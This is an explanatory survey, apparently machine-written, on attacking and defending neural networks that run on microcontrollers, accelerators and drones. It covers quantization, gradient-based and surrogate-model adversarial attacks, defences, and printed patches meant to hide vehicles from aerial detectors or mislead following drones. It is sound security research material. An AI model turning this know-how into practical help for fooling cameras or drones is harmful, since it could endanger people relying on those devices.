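# Security of neural networks that run on connected devices and drones

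## What does it mean to run a neural network on a small device or a drone?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a large set of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted during training on examples. Many people use neural networks through a data centre, where a server receives a picture or a question from their phone and returns an answer. An edge device, such as a doorbell camera, a vibration sensor on a factory pump or a drone, instead runs the network itself, where the data are collected. This changes the security problem, because an attacker can buy the device, open it, and put things in front of its camera.

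Manufacturers accept the limits of small hardware to avoid relying on a network link, protect privacy and save energy. *Onboard Optimization and Learning* (Pavel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the delay of cloud inference at 200 to 300 milliseconds when the link is poor (inference means running a trained network on new input to get an answer). A drone flying at 10 metres per second covers two to three metres in that time, and it gets no answer if the link drops. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) notes that a hospital may not want patient data to leave the building, and that sending raw data by radio can use more power than processing at least part of it on the device.

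### From training to a running device

MobileNetV2, an image classifier that Google designed for phones, is a useful example because chip makers often use it as a benchmark. Given a photograph, it returns a score for each category in its list. Developers train it on large machines, with its weights stored as 32-bit floating-point numbers. *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (Le, Le and Vo, 2026) reports that this version takes 13.6 MB of storage and 6.8 MB of working memory. A typical microcontroller (a small, cheap processor that runs one fixed program) has 1 MB of storage and 320 KB of working memory.

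Quantization closes part of that gap by storing the network's numbers as small integers, usually 8-bit. The scheme in wide use comes from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*. It ties each stored integer z to a real number by

real value = s(z − z0)

where s, the scale, is the size of one step and z0, the zero-point, is the integer that stands for zero. Take s = 0.02 and z0 = 0. The weight 0.371 is 18.55 steps from zero, so the device stores 19 and reads it back as 0.02 × 19 = 0.38. The error is 0.009, and rounding can never cost more than half a step, here 0.01. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification* keeps weights between −127 and 127 with a zero-point of 0, so this scale covers −2.54 to 2.54.

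The values that pass between layers, called activations, often lie on one side of zero, so a different zero-point helps. If a layer's outputs run from 0 to 6, setting z0 = −128 and s = 6/255 (about 0.0235) uses all 256 integers for that range.

A layer multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant called a bias. With integers the sum becomes

z_out = z0_out + M × [Σ z_w (z_in − z0_in) + b]

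where z_w is a stored weight, z_in a stored input, b the stored bias, and M = s_w s_in / s_out converts the total to the output's scale. M is the only number here that is not an integer. The converter works it out in advance, and the device applies it as an integer multiplication followed by a shift of the bits.

Biases stay at 32 bits. A bias is added to a running total of products, so it must use the same fine step as the products, s_w × s_in. With the two scales above, that step is about 0.00047, and a bias of 0.4 becomes the integer 850, which is too large for 8 bits. Jacob and colleagues add that each bias feeds many outputs, so a rounding error in it would push them all the same way. Because the format is so wide, a flipped high bit can do great damage, which a later section covers.

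Jacob and colleagues found that rounding a network's numbers after training works well for large models but makes small ones considerably less accurate. One cause was that all of a layer's output channels had to share a single scale, even though the ranges of their weights could differ by more than a hundredfold. To reduce the loss of accuracy, they imitated the rounding during training. Google's current specification also lets each channel of a convolution (the main operation in image networks) have its own scale.

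The next step is compilation. Google's *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU* explains that, for the company's own accelerator, a converter turns the trained model into a compact TensorFlow Lite file, and a second tool rewrites that file for the chip. The ordinary processor runs any operations that the chip cannot. *NEUROSCOPE*, by Wu, Zou and colleagues, describes two main routes for other devices. In the first, an ahead-of-time compiler turns each operation in the network into its own piece of machine code. In the second, the device receives a general interpreter and a data file that describes the network, and the interpreter reads the file at run time.

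The finished network goes into the firmware, the software that a device stores permanently. *Animal Re-Identification on Microcontrollers* (2025) describes a network that tells individual animals apart, which its developers compiled into the firmware of an Arduino Nano 33 BLE Sense as a constant array. It takes up 84 KB after quantization, compared with 1.97 MB for the server version. Both versions ranked the right animal first 61.1% of the time, but the Arduino version scored lower on mean average precision, a measure of the whole ranking (45.6 against 50.1). The demonstration also stored its test image in the firmware, so it shows that the network runs on the board but doesn't test it with a camera.

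The network's weights and program sit in flash memory, which keeps its contents without power. The intermediate values need RAM, and TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers stores them in one block that the program reserves in advance. A network that needs more RAM than the device has may fail silently, according to *Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025). Device owners can generally access the firmware, as Wu and colleagues note, so they can often access the model inside it too.

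The program takes a camera frame, shrinks it to the size the network expects, converts it to 8-bit integers and runs the layers in sequence to produce scores. Ordinary code then compares a score with a threshold and unlocks a door, sounds an alarm or does nothing. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) treats this last step as part of the model's specification. That is the right view for security, because an attacker usually cares about what the device does, such as whether it unlocks the door.

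### Three classes of hardware

Quantized MobileNetV2 still needs 3.4 MB of storage and 1.7 MB of working memory, so whether a device can run it depends on its chip. The Arduino board above uses a Nordic nRF52840, a typical microcontroller. Nordic Semiconductor specifies a 64 MHz processor, 1 MB of flash, 256 KB of RAM, and a current of 52 microamperes per megahertz. At full clock speed and 3 volts, that comes to about 10 milliwatts.

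The next class is the accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built to run neural networks fast. Google's *Accelerator Module datasheet* (2020) rates the Edge TPU at 4 trillion 8-bit operations per second (4 TOPS) using 2 watts. Google's *Edge TPU Compiler* guide lists roughly 8 MB of on-chip memory for it, enough for all of MobileNetV2's weights. Much of the security research used this chip, though Google's Coral site now lists it as "First-gen".

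The most powerful of these devices are small computers with a graphics processor, such as the Nvidia Jetson family, which run Linux. Nvidia lists Jetson Orin modules with 4 to 64 GB of memory, and its newer Thor series has up to 128 GB and draws 40 to 130 watts.

| Class | Example | Memory | Power | Peak speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microcontroller | Nordic nRF52840 | 256 KB RAM, 1 MB flash | about 10 mW | 64 MHz processor, no neural accelerator |
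| Edge TPU | Coral Accelerator Module | about 8 MB on the chip | about 0.4 W idle, 2 W at peak speed | 4 TOPS |
| Jetson-class computer | Jetson Orin Nano 4 GB to AGX Orin 64 GB | 4–64 GB | 7–60 W | 34–275 TOPS |

Device categories overlap because some microcontrollers include accelerators for neural networks. STMicroelectronics' STM32N647A0, for example, has 4.2 MB of RAM and a built-in accelerator that reaches 0.6 trillion operations per second (TOPS). The maker states an average efficiency of 3 TOPS per watt, so the accelerator would draw about 0.2 watts at that speed.

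A chip's peak speed is a poor guide to how fast a particular network will run on it. In Google's measurements, the Edge TPU ran MobileNetV2 in 2.4 milliseconds at 1.4 watts, but took 48.2 milliseconds to run Inception v3, an older and larger classifier. Memory probably explains much of the difference, since weights that do not fit on the chip have to be loaded from external memory during each run. According to the data sheet, the chip's current can also jump to about 3 amperes, in a pattern that depends on the model. That pattern could help someone identify the model from outside the device.

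Running a neural network on a microcontroller sacrifices accuracy or speed. Le and colleagues collected results on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. MobileNetV2 reached 73.2% accuracy on an Edge TPU. A version cut to 0.3 of its width and given images of 64 by 64 pixels fitted on a 512 KB microcontroller but reached only 34.1%. MCUNet, a network designed for such chips, reached 68.0% on the same microcontroller but needed 463 milliseconds per image. Software matters almost as much as the chip. The cut-down MobileNetV2 took 23 milliseconds with one runtime library and 467 with another, so a defence that doubles the work could add a negligible delay with the faster library and about half a second with the slower one.

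### From a drone's camera to its motors

A drone that flies itself usually carries two computers. The flight controller, normally a microcontroller, keeps the aircraft stable and carries out movement commands. The onboard computer, often a Jetson, runs the neural network and sends commands to the flight controller.

Suppose the drone is following a person. The network receives a camera frame and returns a box around the person, left of centre. A guidance program on the onboard computer turns that offset into a command, say a sideways speed of one metre per second. In the flight controller, an outer control loop, running perhaps tens of times a second, compares the commanded speed or position with an estimate of the actual one, based on satellite positioning, motion sensors and sometimes cameras. The loop uses the difference to compute how far the aircraft should tilt. An inner loop, typically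 running hundreds of times a second or more, compares that tilt with readings from the gyroscope, which measures rotation, and sets the motor speeds. The drone's movement then changes what the camera captures in the next frame.

A fooled network does not normally make the drone tumble, because the inner loop keeps the aircraft balanced while it flies steadily to the wrong place. False gyroscope readings can make the drone lose its balance because they enter the inner loop directly. The flight controller can reject a command that breaks a speed limit or a geographic boundary, but it cannot check whether there was a person in the box.

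When a network steers a drone, each output changes the next input, so tests on still photographs are only a limited guide to how it will perform in flight. A wrong bounding box in one frame may disappear in the next, before the drone has moved much. But a small, steady error can grow, because each wrong turn gives the drone a view that leads to another. Researchers therefore value closed-loop tests, in which the network's output moves the vehicle.

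A drone also keeps moving while its neural network processes a frame. In the figures that Le and colleagues gathered, the object detector YOLOv8s took 226 milliseconds per frame on the original Jetson Nano and 22 on the newer Orin Nano. At 10 metres per second, a drone with the original Nano flies 2.3 metres before it gets a result, and one with the Orin Nano flies about 20 centimetres.

### What differs from a server

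A server sits in a locked building, but strangers can get hold of a camera on a fence or a drone that lands in a garden. They can then measure the device's power use, look for debug ports or read its memory chips. An attacker may not need the victim's own device. Isakov and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker buys the same model of device and times candidate networks on it to work out the structure of the victim's network.

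The network's input is also exposed. Anyone can put something in front of a device's camera, whereas an online service can require a login and limit the number of queries.

Defences must share the device's limited memory and computing power with the network. Microcontroller-class devices have two to three orders of magnitude less of both than ordinary edge devices, according to *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Cryptography often still fits. The Nordic chip, with its 256 KB of RAM, has hardware for AES, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, and Nordic Semiconductor describes it as ready for secure boot, which checks firmware before running it. The paper's claim that such devices cannot run robust protocols like TLS, the encryption behind secure web pages, is therefore too strong as a general statement. It is harder to fit a second network that checks the first, or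 to run the network several times on each input.

Updating a model is harder on a small device than on a server, where an operator replaces one copy and every user gets the new model. A microcontroller in the field may need new firmware, which takes battery power, a radio link and spare flash, and a failed update can leave it unusable. Many units therefore keep the model they shipped with for a long time. However, *A Comprehensive Survey of AI Security Threats* (Cherappa, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes models in combined edge and cloud systems as continuously updated. Frequent updates fix flaws sooner, but an attacker can also target the update channel.

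Finally, a manufacturer usually installs the same model in every unit of a product. An attacker who takes one unit apart and extracts the weights has the weights for all of them, and can use that unit to prepare an input that is likely to fool the model on someone else's device.

### Terms for describing an attack

Whether a network is secure depends on the attacker. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can access. Isakov and colleagues sort attackers' aims into stopping the device from working, learning the user's private data, stealing the model, and making the network give wrong answers.

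Attacks are commonly divided into two types by how much the attacker knows about the network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can calculate how each pixel influences the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and has to learn by trial and error or by training a surrogate model, which is a separate network that imitates the target. Black-box access is the natural assumption for a network on a server, but for one on a device that anyone can buy and open, that assumption may hold only until someone extracts the firmware.

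An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that the network gives a wrong answer. Write f(x) for the network's answer to an input x that it handles correctly. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with the size of δ at most ε

The limit ε keeps the change small, and researchers often measure its size by the largest change to any one pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 8, no value may move by more than 8, which a person would hardly notice. But a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, and the attacker can move each one in whichever direction does most harm. Because the network adds up weighted inputs, thousands of tiny changes can make a large difference to a score. This limit poorly suits a printed pattern in front of a camera, where the attacker may change the colours as much as they like, but only within a small area.

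Edge devices stand out for the ways attackers can reach them, and how that access is described affects how serious an attack looks. Huckelberry and colleagues scored attacks on microcontroller-class devices with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale that runs to 10. They gave tampering with model updates 7.5 and adversarial examples 4.2. The score for adversarial examples is probably too low for cameras, because it relies on the scale's "physical" category, which is meant for attackers who must touch the device. An attacker can show a camera a printed sign without touching it.

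The table sorts attackers by position, but one person can hold several positions in turn. For instance, an attacker could buy a drone, take it apart to learn its neural network's weights, and then place a pattern where another drone of the same type will fly.

| Attacker's position | What the attacker can reach | What that can lead to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In view of the sensor | Whatever the camera, microphone or range sensor picks up | Wrong answers, false distances or positions, inputs that take longer to process |
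| On the network | Messages to and from the device, any interface that answers queries, the update channel if its protection is weak | Intercepted data, a copy of the model's behaviour, a replaced model |
| On the same processor | Timing, shared memory and caches, a share of computing time; the weights too if isolation fails | Clues to the network's structure, late answers, altered weights |
| Holding the device | Debug ports, memory chips, wires on the board, power use and radio emissions; the inside of the chip with laboratory equipment | A stolen model, recovered user data, flipped bits, new firmware |
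| In the supply chain | Training data, ready-made weights, conversion tools, firmware before sale | A backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose) in every unit sold |

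## Does shrinking a network to fit a device make it easier to fool?

Storing a network's numbers in 8 bits, a form of quantization, barely changes its answers to ordinary images. Its behaviour under attack is harder to judge, because quantization interferes with the calculation that most attacks depend on. Early tests therefore made 8-bit networks look harder to fool than they are. Newer results suggest that a suitable attack fools an 8-bit network about as easily as the full-precision original.

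### How an attack chooses its changes

During training, the loss, L, measures how far the network's answer is from the correct one. The gradient of the loss gives the direction and strength of each adjustable number's effect on the loss. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, whereas an attacker increases it by changing the pixels and leaving the weights alone.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, does this in one step:

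x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The sign function reduces each gradient value to +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel value with a non-zero gradient moves by the full allowance ε in the direction that increases the loss.

Changing each pixel value in the direction that increases the loss is far more effective than changing it at random. If each of the 3,072 values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels affects the loss with equal strength g, FGSM raises the loss by about 3,072 × ε × g. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the loss by only about 55 × ε × g, because √3,072 is about 55.

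FGSM assumes that the slope stays the same over the whole step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)))

The clip operation keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. PGD takes more computation than FGSM and usually does more damage.

### Why 8-bit networks seem to resist

Quantization turns a smooth function into a staircase. With a step of 0.02, every value between 0.37 and 0.39 becomes 0.38, so raising 0.380 to 0.385 changes nothing and the slope there is zero. At 0.39 the output jumps, and the slope is undefined. A pixel's gradient is calculated by multiplying the slopes along each path from the pixel to the answer, so a single zero slope makes that path contribute nothing. If every path is flat, FGSM returns the original image, which the network classifies correctly.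 A tester might record this as resistance, although the attack failed because the gradient gave no direction for changing the image. Researchers call this effect gradient masking.

An attacker who sees only the network's scores can estimate a slope by nudging a pixel up and down by a small amount h and dividing the difference in score by 2h. Rounding also makes this estimate unreliable. If the score moves in steps of 1/256 and h is 0.0001, the estimate is zero when the nudge crosses no step and about 20 when it crosses one.

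Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, measured the effect on three small networks: one that sorts photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set, into ten categories; one that detects people; and one that recognises diseases of coffee plants. They tuned each attack on the full-precision network, then ran it with the same settings on the 8-bit version. They also gave the 8-bit version the images that had fooled the full-precision one. On CIFAR-10, zeros made up 70% of the estimated gradient for the full-precision network and 88% for the 8-bit one. The table shows the accuracy that remained on CIFAR-10 after the attacks.

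| Attack | Full-precision network | 8-bit network, attacked directly | 8-bit network, given images made for the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.3% | 87.5% | – |
| ZOO (estimates slopes from scores) | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack (tries random squares, sees scores) | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary Attack (sees only the final label) | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| Carlini–Wagner (white-box) | 0.0% | not possible | 5.6% |
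| AutoAttack (a bundle of four attacks) | 7.1% | not tested | 9.8% |

The ZOO and Square Attack results show the masking. Both attacks did more damage with images made for a different network than with images made for the 8-bit network. A truly robust network would have resisted both sets. In the direct test, ZOO changed no pixels. The Carlini–Wagner and AutoAttack results matter most in practice because they mean anyone with the full-precision version can defeat the 8-bit one. An attacker could get the full-precision version whenever a manufacturer builds a product on a network that the public can download.

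Costa and Pinto nonetheless argue that quantization gives some real protection by moving the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, further from a typical image. The Boundary Attack fooled both versions about equally often, but its changes were about seven times as large on the 8-bit network. (Their overall size, the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes, was 1.38 against 0.19, with pixel values from 0 to 1.) This evidence is weaker than it looks because the attack searches for the nearest point on the boundary but returns only the smallest change it found. If the staircase created by quantization hampers the search, the boundary will seem further away than it is.

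Rounding can also help the attacker. With steps of 0.02, a value of 0.380 that rises by 0.009 still rounds to 0.38, but one that rises by 0.011 rounds to 0.40, nearly doubling the change. On two of the three tasks, the 8-bit network's accuracy fell in sudden drops as the PGD attack made larger changes to the input, while the full-precision network's accuracy fell smoothly.

Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions. Costa and Pinto cite one group that found quantized networks more vulnerable and another that found them less so, while Huckelberry and colleagues judged quantized and unquantized networks similarly robust in a 2024 security survey. Costa and Pinto kept the network's design fixed and changed only the number of bits, so their results don't show whether a 100 KB network is easier to fool than a 10 MB one.

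### Attacking a copy of the network

An attacker can get around the rounding by training a surrogate model without it and calculating the gradient on that model. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues tested this on microcontrollers in *Breaking TinyML* (2026). Their attacker has temporary physical access to the device and replaces the camera's signal with their own images. The attacker sees only the device's reaction, such as an output pin that switches when the network detects a person. They do not know the network's structure or weights, but they know that it uses 8-bit integers and have unlabelled images similar to its training data.

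The researchers sent 50,000 images to the device, recorded its answers and trained a larger network, called a surrogate, to give the same answers. On CIFAR-10 the surrogates agreed with the device on 83% to 84% of images. Two networks that are each right about 84% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on about 70% of images even without copying. The researchers then ran PGD and FGSM on the surrogate to alter test images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, and sent 1,000 altered images to the device.

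PGD cut the 8-bit network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.3% to 38.0%, and FGSM cut it to 50.0%. The person detector lost much less accuracy, falling from 86.1% to 75.7% with PGD and to 73.4% with FGSM. The surrogates for that task were also poorer, with about 70% to 72% accuracy compared with the device's 86%. Huckelberry and colleagues suggest that a two-way choice leaves fewer nearby wrong answers and gives an attacker less information per query.

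They compare these losses with the ones in Costa and Pinto's experiments. On CIFAR-10, PGD caused a loss of 47.3 points, while the best attack that uses scores, a version of the Square Attack, caused the 8-bit network to lose 19.7. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the attacks ran on different copies of the network and PGD's changes to an image could reach an overall size of 1.74, whereas the Square Attack's averaged 0.75. The network lost 81.0 points to the Boundary Attack and 74.5 to GeoDA, a similar method, but both need thousands of queries for each image. On person detection, the Square Attack did more damage than the surrogate method (26.4 points against 12.7), though it needs scores that small devices rarely reveal. The Boundary Attack and GeoDA failed completely on person detection, but they also failed on the full-precision detector, so quantization was not the cause.

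Huckelberry and colleagues' figures do not support their description of their PGD attack as specific to quantized hardware. PGD lowered the full-precision CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 44.6 points and the 8-bit network's by 47.3, a gap small enough to arise by chance with 1,000 images. PGD ranked lower on the full-precision network because other attacks worked better there. One version of the Square Attack lowered that network's accuracy by 82.2 points, but the 8-bit network's by only 5.2. The experiment suggests that quantization makes little difference to an attacker who works on a copy of the network.

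### How long the copying takes, and what it assumes

Huckelberry and colleagues estimated how long 50,000 queries would take on three boards from the average time of 1,000 queries. The fastest board would need half an hour for each task. The camera limited its speed, since at 30 frames a second or less it needs at least 28 minutes to deliver 50,000 images. The slowest board would need 3.4 hours for the CIFAR-10 network, or about a quarter of a second per image, and 2.2 hours for the person detector.

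The Square Attack would take an estimated 9.3 hours or more on the fastest board. At 30 frames a second, that is about a million queries, or 1,000 for each of 1,000 images. An attacker could alter a single image in about half a minute if the device revealed its scores. Copying the network saves time only if the attacker wants more than about 50 altered images.

The attack assumes access to the camera's data line, which is a strong assumption. Someone who controls that line on a victim's doorbell doesn't need an adversarial example, because they can send a picture of an empty porch. The attack makes more sense if the attacker buys a doorbell, copies its network at home and then targets other people's doorbells. But those doorbells take in images through a lens, while the researchers also sent their altered images through the data line and mention stickers and printed clothing without testing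 them. A change of 8 levels out of 255 would have to survive changing light, blur and sensor noise, so attackers outdoors use bold printed patterns instead.

The experiment also favors the attacker by supplying the images. CIFAR-10 has exactly 50,000 training images, so the attacker had every picture that the target had learned from. An attacker could train a rival network on that public set without querying the device, and the paper doesn't test this to show how much the queries added. Assuming that an attacker has suitable images is reasonable for a doorbell, because public pictures of people are easy to find, but recordings from one company's factory pumps would be much harder to get. An attacker who could recover the network's weights, for instance from the chip's radio emissions, would need neither the queries nor the images.

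### Training on altered images

Adversarial training teaches the network to answer correctly even when someone has altered the image. For each training image the developer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights so that it gets the altered image right. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise the average, over all training images, of

max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with the size of δ at most ε

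Training takes several times longer because each PGD step needs its own gradient calculation. The finished network's size and speed are unchanged, which makes this defence attractive for a microcontroller.

Costa and Pinto applied it to the full-precision networks and then quantized them. They also tested feature squeezing, a filter that reduces the number of colour levels and smooths neighbouring pixels before the image enters the network. The table gives the accuracy of the 8-bit networks. For the last column, the attacker ran AutoAttack on the full-precision version and tested the resulting images on the 8-bit networks.

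| Task | Defence | Ordinary images | AutoAttack images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 87.5% | 9.8% |
| | Adversarial training | 81.8% | 73.2% |
| | Feature squeezing | 83.0% | 70.6% |
| Person detection | None | 91.0% | 2.2% |
| | Adversarial training | 78.5% | 81.4% |
| | Feature squeezing | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| Coffee plant disease | None | 97.0% | 9.5% |
| | Adversarial training | 96.0% | 76.9% |
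| | Feature squeezing | 96.9% | 14.4% |

The person-detection figures deserve less weight than the others because two of the results are unexpected. The adversarially trained detector did better on attacked images than on ordinary ones, and a filter that discards detail raised accuracy by more than five points. Differences between the test samples might explain both results.

For the person detector, adversarial training raised the error rate on ordinary images from 9.0% to 21.5%. A doorbell using it would make more than twice as many mistakes in everyday use, even if no one ever attacked it. A likely reason is that classifying every small variation of an image correctly requires a more complicated boundary, and a small network has few weights to represent it. Costa and Pinto tested only one network size for each task, so they could not measure how much extra memory would recover the lost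 accuracy.

They tested the defence properly, by running new attacks against the adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner still reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy to 18.0%, and GeoDA reduced it to 13.0%, the same as without the defence. But GeoDA's changes had to be more than twice as large as before, at about 24 levels out of 255 for a typical pixel value, which a person could see. Adversarial training therefore gives much less protection against an attacker who can make visible changes than against one who must stay unnoticed.

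Ensemble adversarial training did worse, leaving the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network with 8.2% accuracy against AutoAttack. It trains a network on images altered to fool other networks, and its designers meant it to stop attacks that pass from one network to another.

### Filtering the input

Feature squeezing has good CIFAR-10 results in the table, but Costa and Pinto tested it only on images made to fool an unfiltered network. They didn't test an attacker who knows about the filter and includes it in the attack. The filter also failed on the larger coffee-plant images. Costa and Pinto suggest that the attacks had changed so many pixels in those images that smoothing had few unaltered neighbouring pixels to work with.

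Costa and Pinto used the filter to clean every image, without flagging any as suspicious. It therefore raises no false alarms, but it can make the network misclassify ordinary images, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points. They expect the filter to run well on microcontrollers with signal-processing hardware, but they give no timings. They also tried Pixel Defend, which uses a second neural network to repair the image. It performed worse in almost every test, and its more than 2 million weights would not fit in the 1 MB of flash on a typical microcontroller.

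### Watching the chip's power use

In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) try to detect altered images by measuring how much power the chip uses. An image that fools the network tends to produce unusual activity in its last layer, and the chip's power use varies with that activity. They assume the defender owns the device but can't look inside the network, as when a company licenses the network from a supplier.

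The defender first records the chip's power use while the network handles about 100 ordinary images from each category. One recording from each category becomes the reference, and AdvScan calculates how closely the others match it. When a new image arrives, AdvScan records the chip's power use once, compares the recording with the reference for the category that the network chose, and raises an alarm if the match is unusually poor. The defender has to repeat the preparation for new hardware or a substantially changed model.

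Paul and Zuzak tested two microcontrollers with networks for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 images and spoken commands. They report 40 missed attacks and no false alarms across 318,400 ordinary and altered inputs.

The absence of false alarms is hard to square with the statistical test as they print it:

t = (mean of the ordinary matches − new match) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the ordinary matches. If n is the 100 ordinary recordings, as in the textbook version, any input slightly less than half a standard deviation from the mean would trigger an alarm at their threshold, and about 64% of ordinary inputs lie at least that far out. The result is plausible only if their program in effect sets n to 1. Even then, the threshold allows one false alarm per 100,000 ordinary inputs, which for a camera that checks 30 frames a second is about one an hour.

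The analysis adds about 1.6 milliseconds when it runs on the same chip, for a total of 2.6 milliseconds per input, and each trace takes up 10 KB of memory. That delay would be negligible next to the quarter of a second that Huckelberry and colleagues' slowest board took to process a CIFAR-10 image. With a separate chip for the analysis, the total ranges from 13 to 871 milliseconds, depending on the link between the two. It is unclear whether the single-chip version can work as described. AdvScan keeps only the part of the signal around 26.25 MHz, and capturing that directly takes more than 52 million samples a second. The microcontrollers' own converters take about 5 million, and Paul and Zuzak do not explain how they would capture the signal at that rate.

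They did test the detector against an attacker who knows about it, but a weak one. This attacker starts with a strong change to the image and reduces it until the alarm stops. In every trial, the network was by then classifying the image correctly again. (They give the number of trials as 20,500 in one place and 500 in another.) A more capable attacker would look for an image that both fools the network and produces the last-layer activity of a genuine member of the wrong category. The power use might then look normal. Until someone tries this, the detection rate applies only to attackers who don't try to hide from the detector.

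## Can printed patterns mislead a drone's camera in flight?

Printed patterns can mislead a drone's camera in flight at close range. Researchers used a patterned umbrella to draw three consumer drones towards the person they were following. The evidence that a printed pattern can hide a vehicle from a drone tens of metres up is much weaker, and most of it comes from edited images or scale models.

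### What a printed pattern has to survive

The attacks in the last section gave the network exact pixel values. With a printed pattern, usually called an adversarial patch, the ink, the air and the lens each alter the image before it reaches the network.

Distance removes detail. A camera shows an object of length s at distance d as p pixels long, where

p = f × s / d

and f is the focal length measured in pixels. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, simulated a typical drone camera with an f of about 711. From 40 metres up, a 2-metre decal on a vehicle's roof is 36 pixels across, and from 60 metres it is 24. Their decals were 256 cells wide, so at 40 metres the camera blends about seven cells into the width of one pixel. Only coarse shapes survive.

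Printing changes a pattern's colours. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and found the printed colours 46% less vivid on average than those they requested. They then redesigned the decal using only colours the printer could reproduce. In simulation, this made the decal more effective against three networks and less effective against three others. A printer's limited colour range is therefore not a reliable protection against an attacker who plans for it.

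A flat pattern viewed 70 degrees off straight on appears about a third of its true height. Sun and shade change its colours, and movement blurs its detail. Patch designers therefore simulate many angles, distances and lighting conditions, and look for one pattern that works well on average across them. This technique, called expectation over transformation, prepares a patch only for conditions the simulation represents well.

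### Hiding vehicles from above

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches in edited images and on real cars. They designed the patches with full knowledge of the object detector they were targeting, an older model called YOLOv3 that they had retrained to find cars from above. One patch was a 1.19 by 0.84 metre sheet for the car's roof, and another was a border of long strips around the car.

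In edited images, the roof patch cut the detector's mean average precision, a combined measure of missed cars and false detections, from 56.2% to 6.0%. The border cut it to 7.5%. But even a random pattern on the roof cut it to 20.0%, so simply covering the roof accounts for over two-thirds of the roof patch's effect.

Woo and Lee then printed the patches, filmed cars from a building at 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres, and compared the detector's average confidence with and without a patch. In the building footage, the roof patch reduced confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. The border, which had reduced confidence most in edited images, was less effective outdoors, reducing it to 43% in one test and 75% in another. In the drone footage, the roof patch reduced confidence to 21% of normal in shade, but only to 51% and 75% in two tests in direct sun. The range in the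 paper's abstract, 0.197 to 0.343, covers only the building footage and makes the patch look more reliable than it was from the air.

These ratios do not measure how often the detector missed a car, which depends on the confidence threshold for reporting one. The evidence on simulated weather is also mixed. Woo and Lee conclude that simulating rain, fog and snow when designing a patch does not help the attacker, because the resulting patches reduced the detector's confidence less. But those patches lowered its precision slightly more in the unaltered test images.

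*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes an earlier flight test in which the attack failed. A drone filmed a Jeep with a patch about 1.2 metres square fixed to its roof. The patch was designed to make the detector report objects that weren't there, but the detector reported none on the patch and still found the Jeep.

Shrestha and colleagues compared each attack decal with an ordinary decal of the same size, in 2,534 simulated views of three vehicles, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering the roof. Against four object detectors, the attack decals raised the failure rate by at most 2.6 percentage points more than the ordinary ones did. The attack decals worked much better against some segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. For example, DeepLabv3 failed on 76.8%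 of the vehicles it had previously found when they carried the attack decal, and on 17.3% when they carried the ordinary one.

No attack succeeded when researchers stuck printed decals on die-cast model vehicles and photographed them. The researchers calculate that the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, just above the 12.1% rate in simulation. At 95% confidence, that limit corresponds to 21 trials. If the true rate were 12.1%, 21 independent trials would all fail about 7% of the time, so the test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

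Scale models are common in this research because they reproduce the apparent size of a distant object. An object half the size at half the distance looks just as large to the camera. *Environmental Matching Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection* (2024) reports tests with a 2-centimetre patch on a model car, photographed to imitate a view from 30 to 60 metres. On grass, the patch left the detector with a mean average precision of 27.4, compared with 30.8 for a rival patch. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) describes similar tests with model aircraft. Neither setup reproduces haze, wind, or the vibration and movement of a flying camera.

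*EVD4UAV* (2024) tested patches on edited aerial images and found that they generally became less effective as they shrank from 50 to 30 pixels across. Against one detector, the smallest patch lost much of its effect in images taken from 90 metres.

*When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026) describes an attack on trackers, the networks that follow one object through a video. The attack makes the tracker's box drift away from the target and stay away. But it alters the pixels of recorded drone video, so an attacker would need access to the images after the camera had taken them. The test also wasn't closed-loop, because the tracker's output couldn't affect what the camera recorded.

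### How a following drone keeps its distance

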